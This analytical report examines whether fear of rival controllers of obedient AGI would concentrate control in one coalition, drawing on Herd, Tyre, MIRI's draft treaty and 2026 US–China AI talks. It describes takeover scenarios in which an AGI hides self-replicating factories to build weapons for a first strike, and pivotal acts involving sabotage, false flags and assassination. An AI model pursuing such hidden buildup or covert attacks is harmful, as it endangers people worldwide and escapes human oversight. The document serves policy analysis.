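# Whether fear of rivals would put AGI under a single controlling coalition

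## How fear of rival AGIs could shrink the number of controllers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many who write on the subject expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that makes the next one more capable. Most of the worry about such systems concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend. But if engineers solve that problem, or one version of it, by learning to build obedient AGI (also called instruction-following or intent-aligned AGI), which follows the instructions of whoever holds it, they would raise a new problem of who gives the instructions. In this report, the controller is the person, company, state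 or group that gives them, and proliferation is growth in the number of independent controllers.

A controller has reason to fear rivals because an obedient AGI would plan an attack if its controller ordered one, and the controller could give that order in secret. One way to end this fear is a first strike, which means attacking rivals before they can attack or catch up. Another is a pivotal act, a one-time use of AGI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. A controller who could confidently do either would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other actor in the world.

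If fear kept reducing the number of controllers, the result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition does not specify who the agency is, and a single controlling coalition might take any of three forms. A condominium is joint control by two powers that stay separate, here the United States and China. An allied consortium is one AGI project that several friendly states own and oversee together. A hegemon is one state that controls AGI and can deny it to all others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might evolve into a world government, and that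 this possibility is serious enough to affect who should run the project. It weakly favours a government-run project because corporate governance was not designed to hold political power. It is also possible that several controllers remain.

### Herd's argument of August 2024

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, set out the case for thinking that many controllers of obedient AGI would end in disaster. Herd works on alignment, and wrote that he was unsure he wanted to go on helping with it until he had thought through what success would bring. His argument runs roughly as follows:

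1. The builders of the first AGIs will make them take orders.
2. Nobody will use an early AGI for a pivotal act.
3. So controllers multiply, and their AGIs become capable of recursive self-improvement.
4. Among many such controllers, the first to attack probably wins.
5. The least scrupulous controller is the likeliest to attack first.
6. So the least scrupulous controller takes the world, or destroys it in the attempt.

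Herd gives two reasons for the first step. The first is that the people in charge of AGI projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. The second is technical. He thinks obedience is easier to engineer than good values, because an obedient system lets its makers find and correct their mistakes. He adds that even a weak version of the technical reason would give these people an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

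Step 2 depends on a slow takeoff, in which AI takes some time to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An early AGI in such a world could not simply melt the world's AI chips with microscopic machines. Its controller would have to hack into rival projects, sabotage them, and then watch everybody closely enough to prevent new ones. The campaign might fail or end in a nuclear exchange, and the head of a company may lack the nerve to try it. Herd thought a government would be more likely to try, and more likely to set off a nuclear war by trying. In the original text, he had already called it naive to expect governments to leave world-changing power alone. That view conflicts with step 2, which he later abandoned.

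Herd describes how the first attacker could win. A controller orders its AGI to hide, set up factories that build more factories, and use them to become more intelligent and to invent weapons until it has one that is good enough. If the factories are too easy to find, the AGI puts them underground or far from Earth. Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and there is no later round in which the others could punish the defector. A commenter objected that real conflicts almost always have later rounds. Herd agreed that the comparison is imperfect but considers it close enough, because the first controller to defect could be reasonably sure of surviving and prospering, which no nuclear power has ever been. A controller with self-improving AGI and self-copying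 factories also would not depend on trade or allies, as every aggressor so far has.

The fifth step is about selection, which Herd came to regard as the biggest problem. Decent controllers are reluctant to hide a robot army, or to provoke a nuclear exchange between other states to improve their own odds, so they hold off and hope for peace. Controllers without those scruples act sooner. Each new controller therefore adds to the danger even if most are harmless, because the outcome depends on the worst of them.

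Another commenter pointed out that "capable of recursive self-improvement" could mean two things. It could describe an AGI that helps with research and plans the next training run, but such an AGI would still need a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide. It could also describe an AGI that needs no people at all, and only this kind fits the story of the hidden factories. Herd accepted the distinction and said he meant the second kind, which would have to wait until robots of roughly human ability were on the open market. He expected these within ten years. The commenter expected at least two or three years of human-level AI without full self-improvement. Herd feared that governments would become complacent during that period because they saw no immediate danger. They might let AGIs of about human ability spread widely, then find a few years later that all of them were dangerous.

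### Herd's revised conclusion and his fuller scenario

Two days after posting, Herd changed his mind about step 2. He now thought the danger of proliferation was so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving AGI spread, even at some risk. He also thought that a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments could coexist, "but not indefinitely", unless those AIs devised ways of coordinating that no human had thought of. He found none of his readers' suggestions workable.

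In the comments, Herd describes one way this could happen. The first people to talk with an AGI of superhuman ability realize that they must stop others from building one. They include government officials, who will have demanded a part in any decision about its use. The government declares that nobody else should build AGI and calls for a voluntary worldwide moratorium. Because it knows this will be unpopular, it promises to use its own AGI to benefit the whole world. Meanwhile, it has the AGI find and sabotage projects in other countries. If sabotage is not enough, it adds a minimum of force, and Herd mentions false-flag operations and the assassination of key people. The government only partly keeps its promise, helping other governments with food production or the climate but building weapons for itself. It also stays united enough that no single official seizes the AGI. Finally, it uses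 the AGI, by now a superintelligence, to solve the harder problem of giving an AI good values, and launches a successor that no longer takes human orders and prevents anyone from building a rival.

Herd acknowledges that this is the hopeful version, and he would like help judging whether people really would act more sensibly when faced with AGI. He adds that a small group of AGIs could do the same thing if their controllers coordinated well enough. In 2025, he would hope for such coordination between the United States and China in particular.

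Other readers doubted that anybody would act at all. One pointed out that a pivotal act means breaking into other people's computers and damaging their property, which is illegal, and that no AI company had given any sign of planning it. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down everyone else's AGI projects is flawed and that adopting the plan harms the institution that does so. It adds that successful AI labs, fortunately, do not seem to have adopted it. A government is more likely to act than a company, as the commenter on Herd's post granted, and might see the act simply as keeping adversaries from being able to attack. But the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, even though it saw the bomb coming and might have preserved its monopoly by stopping it. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that Washington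 would block every adversary's project in time. That figure is a guess, as is Herd's "probably", while the Soviet case is at least a historical precedent.

### Whether an easy first strike makes a pivotal act easy

A deeper objection, raised by one commenter, is that steps 2 and 4 conflict. To win, the first attacker must remove its rivals and stop others from building AGI and displacing it. An attack that does this is a pivotal act, so if pivotal acts are too hard, the first attacker cannot win. It seems that Herd can keep only one of these premises.

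Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, meaning bloody and dangerous. People with scruples put it off because it is bloody, and by the time somebody does it, it is even bloodier. He granted that the same capabilities serve both purposes. He worried that nobody would use them for a *good* pivotal act (he and others use the term approvingly) and that the worst actor would perform a bad one.

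The reply saves the argument, I think it fair to say, only by moving the obstacle.

Step 2 must now mean that the early controllers are unwilling to stop their rivals, or that they are too weak now but will be strong enough later, when more controllers exist. On either reading, a controller who follows the reasoning has a motive to act early, which is the revision Herd made. Acting early and waiting both reduce the number of controllers in the end. If a careful government acts early, one or a few controllers remain. If everybody waits, and Herd is right about first strikes, the winner of the first strike remains. The two outcomes differ in who remains in control and how many people die along the way.

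All of this assumes that attackers have the advantage, and participants in the discussion under Herd's post did not agree on whether they do. One reader argued that defenders can get the same exponential growth from AGI as an attacker, and that they start with far more resources. Herd answered that the worst actor would be the first to devote everything to military production, while better people hesitated to upend the world. He added that physics seems to favour attack, since it is easy to release a great deal of energy at a chosen spot and very hard to build anything that withstands it, but he conceded that the real dynamics are more complex and the answer is unknown. Another participant thought the whole question depended on whether attackers have the advantage, and was astonished to know of no literature on it beyond an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes.

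### Tyre's conditions for a preemptive act

Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* breaks the question of attack and defence into parts. It starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, that whoever first has AGI must perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He is concerned with an AGI that nobody controls, but Tyre's conditions are about the weapons, so they also apply when the AGI is obedient and the danger comes from the orders it is given.

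The most familiar condition is offence dominance, which means that attacking is easier than defending. Tyre then asks how far intelligence can make up for a lack of material. Suppose two AIs command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few extra drones to fight on even terms, the better-supplied side usually wins. If it needs an enormous number, a small lead in intelligence decides the war, and Tyre calls the conflict intelligence-advantage dominant. The remaining condition is that the weapon is cheap or quiet to develop and deploy.

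According to Tyre, a preemptive act becomes necessary if AGI-driven conflict settles on a weapon that favours either offence or intelligence and that can be built cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons show why the second condition matters. They strongly favour offence, since nobody can do much against a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and long, difficult development, which has let the world hold the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If a person could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current, there would be very little hope of limiting that number.

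Tyre believes that the conditions probably will hold, again because of selection. The attacker picks the front and the defender has to defend it, so one technology that favours attack is enough, however many others favour defence. Each new generation of AI would also open up new technologies, perhaps within months, and each time the balance could change, so an advantage for defence today might not last until next year.

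Tyre reports a good objection to this from a reader. Russia could choose among all the available ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to overrun the country. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the First World War without deciding the war. Tyre suggests that aggressors usually want to take what their victims have, which rules out the most destructive weapons, and that one-sided conflicts tend to end too soon to be remembered as wars, but admits to being unsure. The point about aims supports the objection as much as it supports Tyre, at least where the controllers are governments with cities and trade they want to keep. Only a controller who does not mind ruining the prize would be tempted to use a weapon that wins by ruining it. So Tyre's conditions are not quite sufficient for a first strike by obedient AGI. Such a strike also requires something like Herd's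 fifth step, a controller callous enough to give the order.

### A worked example

Under simple assumptions, the risk of an attack grows with the number of controllers. Suppose each controller has the same chance *p* of launching an attack in any given year, independently of other controllers and other years. With *n* controllers, the chance of no attack in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). For illustration, let *p* be 2%, a figure not based on evidence.

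| Controllers | Chance of at least one attack in ten years | Time until an attack is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | about 17 years |
| 5 | 64% | about 7 years |
| 20 | 98% | under 2 years |

The formula multiplies the number of controllers by the number of years, so two controllers over a century run the same 98% risk as 20 controllers over a decade. This makes Herd's view that a handful of governments could coexist for a time more precise. If the risk per controller is constant, having fewer controllers proportionally lengthens the time it takes to reach a given total risk, but the total keeps growing. One participant in the discussion under Herd's later post, *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, judged that a world of a hundred AGI powers would be too unstable to last more than a few years. That could be true even if the controllers were not especially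 warlike, since a yearly risk of only about 0.23% per controller would give such a world an even chance of lasting three years.

The result is just as sensitive to *p* as to *n*. If each controller's yearly risk is 0.2% instead of 2%, 20 controllers produce a 33% risk over ten years, the same as the two controllers in the table. The nuclear record gives some evidence about which figure is more realistic. If the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had each had a 2% yearly chance of launching a nuclear attack on a rival from 1949 to 2024, the chance of at least one attack would have been 95%. No such attack happened, even though other countries also had nuclear weapons. Either they were lucky or deterrence kept the risk well below 2%. Herd would say that deterrence worked because a nuclear aggressor expected to be destroyed in return, and that an aggressor with AGI might not expect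 this.

The assumption that controllers act independently leaves out effects that could raise or lower the risk of an attack. A controller who believes that a rival is about to attack becomes more likely to attack, so *p* may jump for everyone in a crisis, and it may rise as the number of possible attackers grows. Shared causes also make attacks cluster. For a given average risk per controller, clustering lowers the chance that any attack happens but makes it more likely that one attack leads to several.

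More controllers might also mean better deterrence. A commenter on Herd's post argued that everyone else who wants to survive will always have reason to unite against an aggressor, and that each new member makes this coalition larger and preparations for an attack harder to hide. If *p* fell in proportion as *n* rose, the total risk would hardly change, and the case against proliferation would be much weaker. Herd agreed about nuclear weapons, because additional nuclear powers make retaliation more certain. He thought the number of controllers would matter less with AGI, because the attack could be subtle and the victims might have nothing left to retaliate with. He allowed that surveillance might prevent hidden preparations indefinitely if people were willing to accept it everywhere.

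The formula also assumes that every controller has the same character, which Herd denies. The average would still be 2% if 19 controllers in 20 would never attack and the twentieth had a 40% chance of attacking in any year. The ten-year risk would then be about 10% with 2 controllers, 22% with 5 and 64% with 20. This is lower in every row than before, and nearly all of the risk depends on whether the group includes a ruthless controller. On these assumptions, two peaceful governments can coexist for as long as both stay peaceful, though governments change hands. There is still a case for keeping the group small, but it becomes largely a case for choosing its members carefully.

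### From few controllers to one

If Herd's revised view is right and the first controllers act together to keep everyone else out, they will be acting in their common interest. Each newcomer adds to the danger that every existing controller faces, and the existing controllers can exclude newcomers without giving up their own AGIs. On the table's figures, holding the number of controllers at 2 instead of letting it reach 20 cuts the ten-year risk from 98% to 33%.

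Going from two controllers to one is a different kind of step. It would eliminate the remaining 33%, but only by definition, since a sole controller has no rival controllers to attack. The formula also leaves out what a sole controller might do to everybody else. More importantly, at least one of the two would have to give up its protection against the other or lose it in a war. Neither fear of newcomers nor Tyre's conditions give a reason to accept that. Tyre concludes that somebody must prevent the spread of dangerous AIs, but allows that they might act unilaterally or with the backing of a state or a coalition of states.

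One commenter on Herd's post noted that people use "pivotal act" for two different achievements: gaining control over the world forever, and preventing any other AGI from gaining such control for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, and two or three states that jointly police AGI development would have achieved it. It is doubtful whether they would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because they would decide as one body about building new AGIs but might still decide separately about everything else, including what to do about each other.

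One candidate for the missing reason is that a small yearly risk between the remaining controllers, if it persists, adds up over time. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* suggests another. It argues that the moment when AI becomes decisive will probably be clear only in hindsight, so a state that fears permanent subordination may consider military action, even nuclear action, before a rival gets there. It proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight that the members can verify. This fear does apply among the few remaining controllers, and it gives them a reason to want some arrangement. But they could keep separate programmes under mutual inspection instead of merging, and whether rivals could agree on a merger and trust it is a question for bargaining theory.

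Herd expects that if a superintelligence keeps taking human orders, someone ruthless will eventually be giving them. He therefore wants the last human controllers to hand over to an AI with good values of its own, which would leave no controlling coalition. His 2024 argument supports only the claim that obedient AGI would end up under a few governments, which would share an interest in keeping their number small but still have reason to fear one another. It does not show that they would form a single coalition.

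## The case for joint control by the United States and China

The case for joint control is that if the United States and China both had obedient AGI, they would share an interest in keeping others from getting it. They could act on that interest even while competing for first place, and even though each would be the other's most dangerous rival. Each would only have to fear new controllers of AGI more than it valued the freedom to help its friends get it too.

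### Why two rivals might exclude everyone else

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, published seven months after his first essay, Herd (2025) argues that governments would keep the number of controllers down for selfish reasons. He doubts they would act out of moral duty, but he expects national security officials to recognize AGI as a source of power, as their predecessors did with nuclear weapons, and to want to deny it to others. The United States and China are ahead of other countries in both AI and military strength. They could race each other or cooperate to keep similar systems from other states and private groups.

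To control AGI jointly, the United States and China would need something to offer other countries and something to threaten them with. Herd proposes offering a share of the wealth from the technologies that AGI invents. He thinks the two governments might honour this promise, since sharing costs little when the total is growing exponentially and would give them a strategic advantage in the short term. They would threaten other countries with AI-aided surveillance and with intrusion into the software of anybody who builds AGI anyway. Because American and Chinese weapons and intelligence are so far ahead of everyone else's, Herd thinks the two could potentially enforce a treaty, depending on how much spying and "surgical force" the rest of the world would tolerate. He adds that better AI would make enforcement easier and the concentration of power more dangerous. But seven other countries have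 nuclear weapons, and sabotaging a Russian or French project would be riskier than breaking into a start-up's servers.

The two governments would first have to control their own companies. Herd thinks they could do this without nationalizing them. He imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading American lab and asking, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. If a lab refused, the government could turn to the law on exporting military technology. Herd says he is not an expert in law or government, and his list of statutes came from two chatbots, so this part of the argument is closer to conjecture.

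Another contributor to the forum where Herd publishes expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalize the first labs that build superintelligence, which would give them a temporary monopoly on the weapons it can invent. Like Tyre, the contributor fears cheap weapons that favour attack, and thinks two powers could deter each other from using them but many could not. The contributor therefore expects the two governments to act before their monopoly ends, perhaps by taking over the entire AI supply chain and requiring all later systems to serve their joint purposes. Other people could still use AI to discover drugs, for example, but only through restricted systems that the two governments could monitor.

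The United States and China would have limited time to establish joint control, because training a dangerous AI takes less and less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and about two in ten, even if chips did not improve. Two governments can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but to find every pair of chips in the world they would have to watch nearly everyone. The coalition would therefore have to start early and slow down research.

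By Herd's own account, the US government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Nuclear weapons require scarce material, whereas cryptography is mostly knowledge that anybody can copy. AGI resembles both, because training it takes specialized chips, but its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a file that anybody who has it can run.

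### What the superpowers did about nuclear weapons

Herd's chief precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and the other countries got access to civilian nuclear technology, much as they would get a share of AGI's benefits under Herd's proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the treaty together while they were still building weapons to use against each other.

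Two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, model the treaty as collusion between the superpowers in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Economists use "collusion" for firms that all gain by limiting sales, although each would gain more by selling extra while the others held back. A toy example shows how this could apply to nuclear weapons. Suppose a superpower gains 3 points when its own ally gets the bomb and loses 4 when its rival's ally does. It also loses 1 point for every new nuclear state, whichever side that state is on, because any of them might start a war or lose a weapon. In the table, Washington's score comes first.

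| | Moscow restrains its ally | Moscow lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains its ally** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **Washington lets its ally arm** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Each superpower scores higher by letting its ally arm, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to both allies having the bomb. If they face this choice every year, and each would respond to a breach by letting its own ally arm from then on, restraint is worthwhile for any government that values next year at least 40% as much as this one. If each superpower instead lost 3.5 points for every new nuclear state, rather than 1, letting an ally arm would lose points even when the rival held back, so each would restrain its ally without any agreement.

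The case for US–Chinese collusion is strongest if AGI resembles this last version. Herd's fear of the ruthless controller suggests that it might, since a controller who attacks everybody also attacks the country that helped it get AGI. If the danger is smaller and the two governments do need an agreement, AGI makes the agreement more fragile, because a breach that gave one side a decisive strategic advantage would leave the other unable to respond the following year.

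The history fits the picture of collusion fairly well. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany, and Washington gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germans. But each superpower kept its own arsenal under its own command, and the Soviet arsenal went on growing for nearly two decades after 1968. The two also did not keep nuclear weapons from every other country. The treaty is good evidence that enemies can restrict others for a long time, but it counts against the idea that doing so turns them into a single controller.

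They have also found it much harder to agree on force than on rules. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe one attempt in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history of American policy towards China's bomb programme. In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, President Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or would accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The Johnson administration considered joint action again in September 1964, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted, and China tested one the next month.

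The Soviet Union had reasons to agree. It had quarrelled with China, shared a long border with it and had already withdrawn its help for the programme. Yet it would not join the United States, its main enemy, in attacking another communist state, even though the two signed the test ban a few weeks after Harriman's approach. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, and the Americans gave no encouragement. The parts of Herd's plan that involve sabotage and surgical force are closer to these proposals than to the NPT. A joint attack would be especially hard to arrange if the target were an ally of one of the partners, as Britain is of the United States.

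The shared interest in nuclear restraint has survived the Cold War. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. All three countries already have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China would be in roughly the same position with AGI if they colluded over it.

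### A coalition that would stop AGI instead of owning it

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would also put the United States and China in charge, but would have them stop the technology's development. The two countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join later, but Scher and his colleagues want to limit how many parties must approve a change so that the rules can be updated quickly.

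The agreement would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already in use in 2025. Existing models would remain available. The members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms would otherwise let small training runs produce dangerous systems. The halt might last for decades.

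The United States would achieve little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover every country. They expect most countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, and suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. States that refused would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If one of them kept building superintelligence, members could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt it. The draft compares this to past interventions against violations of arms control agreements.

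Jointly enforcing a prohibition, as MIRI's agreement proposes, would restrict different countries than jointly controlling AGI would. Under the NPT, the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons and asked other states not to acquire any. MIRI's agreement would most restrict the countries leading it, because they are closest to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. Superpower collusion is therefore a reasonable precedent for getting smaller states to comply, but a poor one for getting the superpowers to restrict themselves, which is the hardest part of the plan.

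A halt would, however, leave the two governments with less to fight about, because neither would have an AGI and they would not have to agree on its orders. If they owned AGI jointly, they would have to settle what it should do, keep one each, or build a system that serves both, like the jointly built AI in the scenario *AI 2027*. A halt also gives more warning of a breach, because a government that cheats still has to train a more capable model. A government that already had an obedient AGI could begin an attack by ordering one. Scher and colleagues concede that the warning might be short, because their plan leaves existing AI chips in place. They considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, after which a cheater might need a decade or more, but chose the more permissive plan to preserve the benefits of current AI.

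The two governments' preference for halting AGI or owning it probably depends on whether they expect it to obey them. MIRI's main reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what people want. A government that came to believe its AGI would obey would no longer have that reason to halt, and would see only that the agreement kept it from having something valuable. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and concentrated power. This is true for the world as a whole, but a government that expects to hold the power itself may not count its concentration as a risk. It would have a much stronger motive to exclude others from AGI than to stop developing it.

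One kind of coalition could also lead to the other. The draft lists a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Two governments that had policed a halt together for decades would already have some of the institutions such a project needs.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

As of late November 2026, the United States and China are competitors that hold talks about AI risk. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times during the year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting, the two countries committed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

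*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of these commitments, which differ slightly in wording. The White House said the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council announced agreement on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both mentioned the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement alongside tariffs, drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

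The main disagreement was about the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and China's own text used "AI". Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the title of the Dialogue does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. The two countries have used a shared phrase with different meanings before. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May summit and concludes that both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it.

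The channel's purpose was also unclear. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to the broadcaster VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. But he said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

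Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations shortly before the Shenzhen summit. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the direct channel so that each side could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He presented these steps as a way to combine competition with responsible leadership.

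Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that an AI makes and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The second version would leave out smaller operations. Xi's reported remarks were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called for better coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control.

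Trump's own account was even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters and is translated here. It is unclear whether officials also held the session of the Dialogue planned for November. The month certainly produced a meeting of the leaders and an agreement in principle about military AI, but the two governments have yet to settle the details.

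Neither the September commitments nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a promise to keep AGI from other countries. Bessent came closest to describing collusion in May, when he told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep the models from non-state actors, according to *Bessent* (2026) on the blog Awesome Capital. Keeping a model from criminals and terrorists is a much smaller aim than keeping one from France or India, but a senior official was still describing a shared interest in denying others access. The promise to keep humans in command of military AI gives Herd's case less support, because an obedient AGI that attacked on a human's orders would satisfy it completely.

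### Catching up, parity and the chance of a treaty

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that competition complicates any AI cooperation because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he thinks September's modest results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. If he is right, China would refuse any deal that kept it permanently in second place. A halt on MIRI's terms would stop the United States too, but China might still object to stopping while behind.

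Supporters of collusion can answer that China could keep trying to overtake the United States while both kept third countries out, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. I find this convincing on this point, but American policy currently counts China among the countries to be kept out. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators believe such limits will push China towards self-sufficiency, and that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July. Those partnerships do not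 amount to sharing AGI, but China could damage them by telling its partners that they may never build their own.

Serious talks may have to wait until the two countries are roughly equal, because until then the leading country hopes to win outright and the other suspects that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. But Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks on AI at all if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Their remarks concern talks in which neither side has to give up anything important, so they don't show that a leading country would accept a limit on its own programme.

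The nuclear record suggests that unequal rivals can agree to restrict other countries, but may need to be closer to parity before they limit themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT in 1968, the Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads. They began talks on limiting their own strategic weapons the following year, as the Soviet Union approached parity in long-range missiles. By analogy, the United States and China could collude against newcomers before reaching parity, but might need parity to agree to halt their own AGI development. The analogy is weaker if AGI improves itself, because even a small lead could then grow quickly. A later section discusses the instability of unequal pairs.

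Some analysts doubt that an AI arms control treaty is possible. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own draft that the political will does not currently exist. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV, in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, that the summit would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China.

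Herd would reply that political will depends on what people have seen. Nuclear weapons went from an abstract idea to the central issue of world security after Hiroshima, and he expects the same to happen with AGI as its abilities become visible. MIRI's plan relies on a similar change of mind and begins with confidence-building and transparency measures, which could include the incident channel. Collusion might not need a treaty, since each government could restrict its own companies and allies after an informal understanding with the other.

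But alarm about AGI could also make the two governments compete harder. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb programme, and the superpowers took 23 years to reach the NPT. At a press conference in November 2026, Trump said that the United States and China could work on safeguards together, and also that "whoever wins SI wins", Global Times reported. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by the newspaper, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That would let the two countries act together against newcomers, but neither would get a share in the other's AGI.

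## The case for a consortium of allied democracies

Joint American and Chinese control would unite the two governments with the most reason to fear each other, whereas the members of an allied consortium would start out fearing each other far less. Britain and Japan, for example, rely on American help for their defence and do not prepare for an American attack. If fear of rivals leads those who control AGI to join together, allies can at least agree on who the rivals are, and they need less protection from one another while dealing with those rivals.

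The allies also control things that the United States needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes both companies' contributions as currently irreplaceable. Together with American chip designers, the two companies could keep the best hardware from everyone outside the group. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also have long practice in sharing intelligence and keeping it secret as the Five Eyes, and they could extend those arrangements to a jointly owned AGI.

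The leading labs in the democratic world are American, so a consortium would give the allies a share of control over an American AGI rather than merge several existing projects. In return, the allies would promise not to build their own and would help stop outsiders from building one. Whether this counts as joint control depends on how large their share is.

### From Amodei's entente to a slower race

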